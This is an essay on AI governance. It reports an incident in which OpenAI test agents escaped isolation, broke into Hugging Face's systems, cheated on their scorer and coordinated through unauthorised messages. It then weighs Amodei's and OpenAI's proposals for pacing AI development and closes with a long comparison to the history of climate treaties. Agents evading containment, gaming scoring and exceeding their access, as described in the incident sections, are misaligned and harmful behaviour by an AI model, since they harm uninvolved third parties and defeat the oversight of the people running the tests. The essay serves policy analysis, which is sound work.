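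OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Its engineers noticed the failures, which did little damage. But the episode also counts against the assumption of continuous progress. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same kind of barrier, so experience with them gave little warning of a model that kept trying for an hour until it found a way past. Although OpenAI quickly took the public posting down, other people had already used the idea in their own work. The idea was a harmless trick for training small language models faster, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

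### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators established that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The attack happened during internal tests of how well several models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and relied on isolation from the internet to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped this isolation, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

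The investigators traced the attack largely to attempts to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. The agents rarely gave up, shared what they found and took on one another's goals. Most already had the correct answer through cheating, but many kept attacking because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, and none of this improved their scores.

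METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Amodei, who cites METR's report, writes that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program that scored them.

OpenAI had received warnings. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and they let the tests resume. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that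 the company has since admitted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

This counts against the argument that a small release limits the harm, because OpenAI had not released the model. The victim, Hugging Face, had not agreed to take part in the test. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga claim in *Agile AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, that the most serious operational risks arise some time after deployment, as systems adapt and interact. They offer no figures, and Banifatemi works for a firm whose monitoring product the article recommends. At Hugging Face, the serious harm came before public deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European law may not cover the unreleased model.

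On the other hand, developers learned a good deal, and Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic discovered that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Meta later made a similar admission. OpenAI now favours training its most advanced models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A committee deliberating in 2023 probably would not have known to ask about test agents cooperating through channels nobody had given them.

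A society can deliberate about such facts only if it receives them. OpenAI and its outside investigators published reports, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's technical report included almost none of the models' recorded reasoning, while METR's report did include it. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested a dangerous product without adequate supervision and then hid information from the public. Altman disputes that description. He has suggested public reporting of AI accidents, modeled on aviation, according to Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026). The incident register that Reuel and Undheim proposed in 2024 would serve a similar purpose, but companies could not opt out.

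### Failures that people survive

The objection remains that people can learn only from failures they survive. Regulators can learn from a reactor accident because it leaves most of the country, and the regulator, intact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that a misaligned superintelligence would be able to destroy humanity. If so, a trial on any scale could be the last. The final row of the table describes this situation, with a far larger harm.

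Supporters of the parallel view reply that AI has not failed in this way. Its failures so far have mostly been visible and limited, and developers have corrected many of them. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman's argument that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. But the car also shows how late such rules can come. The United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, sixty years after the Model T went on sale, and Collingridge himself used the car as an example of control that came too late. Still, each crash killed a limited number of people, and the survivors could go on improving the rules.

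The record supports the reply for the systems that produced it, but it is weaker evidence about later ones. The failures may have stayed small only because the models could not do more. Amodei thinks that a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as those at Hugging Face, could have caused catastrophic damage. His example is a takeover of the entire internet, which he says could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast, and he offers no measurement to support it. But OpenAI made a related concession in 2025, when it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

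The number of unnoticed failures is also unknown, and a count of known failures, which leaves them out, will always make failures look easy to observe. Anthropic found its own breaches only when OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look, and OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for two months before the company understood what they were doing.

These doubts matter much less for a chatbot that flatters its users than for agents that can break into other companies' computers. The case for deliberating alongside development is strong where a developer can try a system on a small scale, see what goes wrong and withdraw it. Somebody has to decide when a new model no longer meets those conditions. OpenAI promised in 2023 to change course if the risks of deployment outgrew the benefits, but it did not say how it would measure either or name an outside body to judge. OpenAI still made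 the decision itself when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026.

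## Proposals to slow AI development so that oversight keeps up

In June 2026 Amodei, the head of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, proposed giving the government a part in such decisions. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, Amodei wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thought policymakers' first moves were already at least a year late.

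He also said he had not asked for binding rules sooner because of the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents, which would supply evidence for stricter rules later. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, above all in cybersecurity.

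Dario Amodei's essay proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying draft law would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. None of these measures would slow development directly. Amodei reserved tougher ones for a time when AI resembled nuclear material more than aircraft.

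### From asking for brakes to asking for a slowdown

A month later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Someone could sign this request for the means to slow development while opposing any slowdown at present.

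The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Signatories' personal comments show that the wording allowed quite different interpretations. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

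In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan found three claims implicit in the statement: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They were uncertain about all three but still recommended preparing, through measures that would have little downside if the danger proved imaginary. They argued for the option value of having government tools ready, since there may be no time left to develop them if a slowdown becomes necessary.

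By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He believed recursive self-improvement had been drastically speeding up progress since the summer. The evidence is disputed, as the economist Noah Smith shows in a summary on his blog, Noahpinion. METR, which had access to internal Anthropic data that outsiders cannot check, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at the company. The writer Ramez Naam had argued in September that AI could still automate only short pieces of research and that overall progress showed no sign of accelerating.

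The September plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Without this, nobody could verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.
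- Democratic governments would seek agreement with China at four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, mainly for work on alignment. He added that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give more time for "the necessary public deliberations". In his plan, public deliberation is an additional benefit of the delay, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made public support a condition for ending a delay.

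In the earlier example, even a partial slowdown can be worthwhile. Building at once had a value of 4, with a 0.2 probability of harm. Suppose that slower development loses a quarter of the first period's benefit, so a harmless system yields 7.5 and then 10. If nobody uses the extra time well, the value falls to 0.8 × 17.5 − 0.2 × 60 = 2. If safety work halves the probability of harm, the value rises to 0.9 × 17.5 − 0.1 × 60 = 9.75. The slowdown is better than building at once if it reduces the probability below about 0.17. A long halt gives up more benefit, so it has to reduce the probability further to be worthwhile.

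A theoretical argument also supports limiting speed when nobody knows whether people will learn more by waiting or by building. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who can learn both ways. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may grow in a given time, gives the best worst-case guarantee across possible learning processes. The result concerns a technology whose scale a regulator can observe and cap, which is a large assumption for AI.

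### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) named five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what each principle would require of companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents. |
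| Testing and auditing | A government agency or a licensed third party tests models. The authorities may stop training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable. |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators check safety work from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A much more capable model may not help to improve its successors for some 60 to 90 days. An agency may extend the wait. |
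| Pacing the frontier | The authorities may stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fall short of what its capabilities demand. |

Amodei's June proposal focused on release. The November principles also cover training and internal use, which is when the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage. The principles so address Janků's complaint that testing before release comes too late, without requiring anyone to prove a model safe before it exists.

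The fifth principle is the purest form of the paced view. It sets no date, and a company that improved its safeguards quickly could also build quickly. How strict it would be depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company may continue until the authorities object, the principle resembles the 1938 US drug law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, which would be closer to the 1962 law.

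Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed the federal law would still have to pay for harm they caused through carelessness.

### The waiting period

Of the five proposals, only the speed limit sets a waiting period in days. The period begins when a company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, the company may not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This gives human researchers time to examine the model before it influences its successor. Amodei calls the rule a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

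Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait for new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. During the 14 days, Anthropic may still use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe for internal use.

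This exception makes sense because safety researchers need the best available tools, but it limits what the rule can prevent. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and a ban on using them to improve other models would not have stopped that test.

The wait also wouldn't delay AI progress by very much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each extra day of waiting added about two days of delay. At that rate, a company would have to wait about six months with each new model to delay superintelligence by a year,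 the lower end of what Amodei hoped for in September.

The estimate depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI contributes to research. It also leaves out the other four principles. The fifth principle could delay a model for much longer if its safeguards were not good enough, and an agency could also extend the waiting period. But if an extension had no limit, the company would in effect be waiting for the agency's approval.

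### What fits into 14 or 90 days

A couple of weeks is long enough to test a finished model and for evaluators to read the results, but it may not be long enough to discover problems nobody thought to test for. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm 68 days after the agents' first unauthorised message. A wait of 14 or even 60 days would have ended before then. Evaluators looking for such behaviour would probably have found it sooner, since an OpenAI team had noticed some of it within weeks.

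Making a law takes far longer, as Amodei said when he compared Congress with Treebeard, and a treaty also needs other governments to agree. Each new model brings another wait, and public deliberation can continue from one model to the next, so the time available for it is the total delay. But a total of 126 days is still well short of the several years Congress can take. The year or two Amodei hoped for might be enough for a regulator to write rules under an existing law, or for a citizens' assembly to report.

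| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait, for each model | 14 days |
| Wait in the proposed law, for each model | 60 to 90 days, extendable |
| Total delay from a 60-day wait, as Gould and Bostock estimate | 126 days |
| Delay that Amodei hoped for in September | One to two years |
| Time Congress can take to act, by Amodei's account | Several years |

So the waiting period helps a society that has already settled its rules and needs time to apply them to a new model, but it offers little to one still arguing about what the rules should be. Amodei's proposal also depends on the slow process he complains about, because the 60-to-90-day wait binds nobody until Congress passes a law. Until then, commitments are voluntary, and Amodei warns that a single company breaking its word could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση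 μοντέλων* (2026). President Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

Involving more people in the deliberation would probably lengthen it further. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues, in reply to Amodei's June essay, that risks on the scale he describes require more than coordination among democracies. It proposes a process in the UN General Assembly in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. These states have a strong claim to be heard, since they would share the harm. But a delay of a few months is less likely to be enough if more governments have to agree.

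### OpenAI's limits without a calendar

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, hours after Amodei's proposal. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

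Like Amodei's fifth principle, the second part of the proposal makes further progress depend on safeguards. Neither includes an estimate of how long those will take, so a threshold could delay developers for a week or for decades. The first part is more ambitious, because a developer with excellent safeguards might still have to stop if people did not want AI to be that much smarter than they are. Altman said in a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He called this "a very deep question" and his proposal "a high-level idea".

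A decision of that kind requires more public deliberation than anything in Amodei's five principles. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. If no public body sets the limits, the companies will have to interpret society's wishes themselves.

The first threshold would concern monitoring, because OpenAI finds it harder to follow what its models are doing as they become more capable. To locate the threshold, OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

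This gives a single number for progress, but the number has serious weaknesses. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at solving problems without crossing the threshold. The limit in the EU's AI Act, which counts arithmetic operations, can also miss gains from better algorithms. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores either, because they come from the company's internal code.

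Measurement is a problem for every version of the paced view. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued on the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred talk of pacing to talk of a pause. Amodei models his speed limit on SALT, the American-Soviet agreements that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference. A waiting period is also easier to check than a rate of progress, since evaluators only need to know when training ended and how the company has used the model since.

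### Too weak, too convenient, or beside the point

Many critics want something stricter. Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the plan's premise that careful companies can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without argument. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so the strategy adds too little safety to justify the extra speed.

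Amodei answers that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian countries might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also presents the five principles as a minimum. They will seem sensible to people who expect good engineering to control superintelligence. People who expect it to fail will think the principles only delay disaster, but even they should prefer a weak law to none, unless passing it would reduce support for a stronger one. Mowshowitz himself agrees with Amodei about liability and about leaving states free to go further.

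Others suspect that AI companies call for a slowdown out of self-interest. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that the September essay was a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cites an old argument by the economist George Stigler that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An agreement between leading companies to limit the rate of progress could also protect their lead, and new competitors might find it harder to pay for testing and evaluators.

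The details of the November plan count partly against this suspicion. A company trying to protect itself would want federal law to override stricter state laws and would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June described how state law would be overridden in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depended. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but a legislature has more reason to watch the antitrust waiver than the waiting period, because the waiver would let rivals limit competition while the waiting period would constrain them.

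Noah Smith thinks the debate over slowing AI is largely irrelevant. If AI can set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement, he argues that halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He accepts that slowing down might help alignment research keep up if progress were steady, but says the research would fall behind immediately in an explosion. He adds that steady progress will soon make AI superhuman in most fields anyway.

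This is a good objection to slowing the general trend, but it applies less clearly to a waiting period, which would still operate after the explosion had begun. If each generation must wait 60 days before it can work on the next, there can be at most six generations a year, however quickly AI systems do research. With a 14-day wait, there could be 26. The limit would work only if companies obeyed it and if older models could not do most of the same work, which is the gap Gould and Bostock found. A delay of a few years could also matter a great deal if people used it to reduce the danger, as in the example where the probability of harm fell by half.

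Smith's objection assumes that pacing trades progress for time, but Venkatesh Rao denies that it has to. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), he argues that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a soldiers' saying about working carefully enough that nobody has to do the work twice. Fist and Khan similarly suggest that, with the right preparation, society might manage the risks while AI advances faster and spreads more widely than it does today. A serious accident can stop a company's work for longer than a precaution would have, and it can turn the public against the technology. Whether Rao is right depends on how often haste causes such accidents, because a mandatory wait delays every model whether or not an accident would have happened. If a 60-day wait before each model delays progress by about four months in all, it makes progress faster only if it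 prevents more than four months of expected interruption.

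## Global warming: how long each step from warning to agreement took

Amodei's waiting period would need an act of Congress, and the later steps of his plan would need an agreement with China. Governments have been trying to reach international agreements on global warming for more than three decades. People cause the warming mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air. Governments wrote their first climate treaty in 15 months, but they have never agreed on how much each country must cut its emissions.

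### From the first calculation to the first treaty

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He expected the warming to come slowly and later wrote that people might enjoy it, so he gave governments little reason to act.

President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers gave a clearer warning in November 1965. They expected carbon dioxide in the air to rise by about a quarter by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate noticeably. The only countermeasure they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans so that the Earth would absorb less sunlight, and they did not propose burning less fuel.

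In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would bring about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to its report contained the warning that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Nine years later the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science for governments. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate for a doubling was still 3°C, so a government that put off its decision in 1979 to get a better central estimate would have had the same one 42 years later. Researchers had learned a great deal by then, including that the warming had begun, and they had narrowed the range.

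Diplomats opened formal talks in February 1991 and adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The Convention committed its members to preventing dangerous interference with the climate and to reporting their emissions, but it did not bind any of them to a particular cut. Governments had written two climate treaties by the time there was an extremely strong scientific consensus on human responsibility for warming. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), an article on what AI summits can learn from the climate talks, dates that consensus to 2001.

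| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US advisers' report, 1965 | Framework Convention, 1992 | 27 years |
| Founding of the IPCC, 1988 | Framework Convention, 1992 | 4 years |
| Start of formal talks, February 1991 | Framework Convention, May 1992 | 15 months |
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol in force, 2005 | 13 years |
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 23 years |
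| Framework Convention, 1992 | First joint call to move away from fossil fuels, 2023 | 31 years |

How long the world took to agree on global warming therefore depends on when the count starts and what counts as agreement. The 27 years from 1965 include two decades when hardly any diplomats worked on the problem. The 15 months show how fast diplomats can write a treaty once governments tell them to, if it leaves out the hardest question.

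### From a framework to limits

The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. To enter into force, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36%, did not ratify. Russia had produced 17% and all the others together only about 47%, so the Protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which ratified in late 2004. It entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

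A conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 was supposed to produce a broader successor to the Kyoto Protocol. It ended with a short political accord, which the conference noted but did not adopt. Governments reached an agreement in Paris in December 2015 by no longer trying to negotiate each country's emissions cut. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it. The treaty entered into force less than 11 months after it was adopted.

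Perlo calls the Paris Agreement "a meager pact" and says it took 21 years of conferences, though the first was in 1995, 20 years before the agreement. His complaint fits the chronology, in which governments agreed quickly when a text required little of any one country and took longer when it assigned cuts. They did not jointly call for a transition away from fossil fuels, the main cause of global warming, until a conference in Dubai in December 2023.

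### Why the cuts were harder to agree on

Agreement is difficult partly because a country pays for its own emissions cuts now, while most of the benefit comes later and goes to others. Suppose there are a hundred equal countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 1, and each cut prevents 5 in damage, with the benefit shared equally among all of them.

| What a country does | Sum | Its gain |
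|---|---|---|
| Cuts alone | 0.05 − 1 | −0.95 |
| Cuts, and so do all the others | 100 × 0.05 − 1 | 4 |
| Lets the other 99 cut and does nothing | 99 × 0.05 | 4.95 |

Every country would gain from a general agreement, but each would gain slightly more by staying out of it, which economists call free-riding. The long delay before the damage makes agreement harder still. Suppose a cut in emissions costs 1 now and prevents damage of 5 in fifty years. If people discount the future at 3% a year, that benefit is worth about 1.14 today, barely more than the cost. At 4% it is worth 0.70, and the cut appears to cost more than it saves, even for the world as a whole. People who accept the same climate science can therefore disagree about whether to act on it.

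The US Senate showed its reluctance to pay for others in July 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind industrialised countries without also binding developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries. As Perlo recounts, American politicians saw that they would be capping their own economy while China could go on fuelling its growth with coal.

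China and other developing countries saw the same exemption as fair, since industrialised countries had been burning coal for far longer. Negotiators can divide the burden by current emissions, emissions per person, or total emissions since the Industrial Revolution, and each method favours some countries over others. Saudi Arabia's negotiator was still making the historical argument in November 2026, when he said that Arab countries had produced less than 2% of past emissions and that rich industrialised nations should bear the main responsibility (Vasilopoulos, *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*). Poorer countries also want money to cope with a warmer climate, so each round of talks is partly about who pays whom.

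Companies that sold fossil fuels gave governments a further reason to hesitate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the oil company's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is about what happened. Meanwhile, the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was.

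The study shows what ExxonMobil knew, but it cannot show how many years of delay the company's public statements caused. The Senate might well have voted the same way in 1997 if every oil company had told the truth. Still, the case is relevant to AI because private companies again hold much of the evidence about the danger. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts written soon after the open letter of March 2023, notes in AI's favour that many people who build it openly acknowledge serious risks, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history.

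### A rule that nobody can vote to change

The members of the Framework Convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). Under the Convention, they must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. At the first conference, in 1995, they could not agree on a voting rule, and oil exporters were among those who insisted on consensus. They have applied the other draft rules ever since, but without a voting rule they still have to make substantive decisions by consensus.

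The president of a climate conference has some room to judge whether consensus exists. In 2010 the Mexican president of the Cancún conference declared consensus over Bolivia's loud objection. But a president can hardly do this when dozens of countries object, as they did at the end of COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

Turkey presided over COP31 and Australia led the negotiations. Their main task was to secure a cover decision, which they called the Antalya Pact. A cover decision states a conference's political message and includes commitments that do not fit into the technical talks. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia would not accept any mention of fossil fuels, which the European Union and many others insisted on.

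The final draft left the words out. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level and acknowledged that temperatures would soon exceed it. Under the draft, countries would raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 and greatly expand carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. *União Europeia diz não, e COP31 fica sem acordo político* (Exame, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had demanded the passage on carbon capture, which opponents thought would help countries justify continued use of fossil fuels.

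Both sides thought it mattered that the draft did not name the transition away from fossil fuels. The draft referred to the transition only indirectly, by "recalling" the Dubai decision of 2023 "in its entirety", according to *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026). An EU spokesman told the conference that the bloc would not accept "negotiating backward in time".

Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports that talks ran almost 50 hours past the scheduled close, which made COP31 the longest climate conference so far. On Sunday 22 November the conference president, Murat Kurum, put two texts to the final session. One was the Antalya Pact, and the other covered less controversial matters, such as a programme on mountains, which his team had moved into a separate text hours earlier. The EU, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands,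 Vanuatu, Belize and a group that includes Switzerland, Mexico and South Korea refused the pact. China, India, the Arab Group and the African Group accepted it. Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) quotes Kurum as telling delegates, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text." Neither text was adopted.

There was no vote, so nobody knows what a majority wanted. The European Parliament's researchers say that more than 130 parties refused to adopt the text. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse. They write for the Third World Network, which reports on the talks from the developing countries' side. They dispute the EU's claim that 130 countries backed a plan for leaving fossil fuels, saying that groups amounting to more than 100 developing countries did not support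 the plan. The two counts concern slightly different questions, but they are hard to reconcile because the Convention has fewer than 200 members.

Panama wanted the conference to open a path to decisions by simple majority, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. A vote at Antalya would have produced a result, but it might have adopted the draft that omitted fossil fuels. Majority voting would make decisions faster without necessarily making them stronger, and the outvoted countries could still refuse to carry them out.

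Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, said that changing the system is especially hard "when you also need consensus to change consensus". The conference's agenda included an item on how it takes decisions, but delegates could not agree on it. It passed automatically to the next year's agenda under one of the draft rules they do apply.

Some action went ahead despite the consensus rule. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) records that the conference adopted many separate decisions, though most were limited or procedural. Around 80 countries signed the 35% electricity target as a voluntary pledge outside the negotiations. The conference in Brazil a year earlier had also produced only a voluntary plan on fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). Ana Toni, that conference's chief executive, pointed out that countries had already agreed on much of what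 they must do, and that "implementing it does not require consensus".

### An agreement can lose a member

Governments can leave an agreement after reaching it, which the figures for how long agreement took don't show. The United States has reversed its position on climate agreements with each change of president since Bill Clinton. Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The country joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left in November 2020 under Donald Trump, and returned three months later under Joe Biden. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The United States sent no delegation to the conferences of 2025 and 2026.

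UNEP publishes an annual *Emissions Gap Report* that compares what governments have promised with what they would need to do to meet the Paris goals. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP calculated that the American withdrawal would cancel 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming. The outlook in the next edition was worse, partly for the same reason, as a co-author explains in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

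The withdrawal also produced a misleading sign of progress. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the gap between countries' pledges and their policies appeared to narrow in 2026, largely because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge, which American policy had not been on course to meet.

### What happened while governments negotiated

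Emissions grew throughout this process. UNEP measures all greenhouse gases together by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. On this measure, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and 0.8% a year since 2016. Those rates imply emissions of roughly 35 billion tonnes in 1990, while the IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated about 38 billion. Annual emissions have therefore risen by between a half and two thirds since formal talks began.

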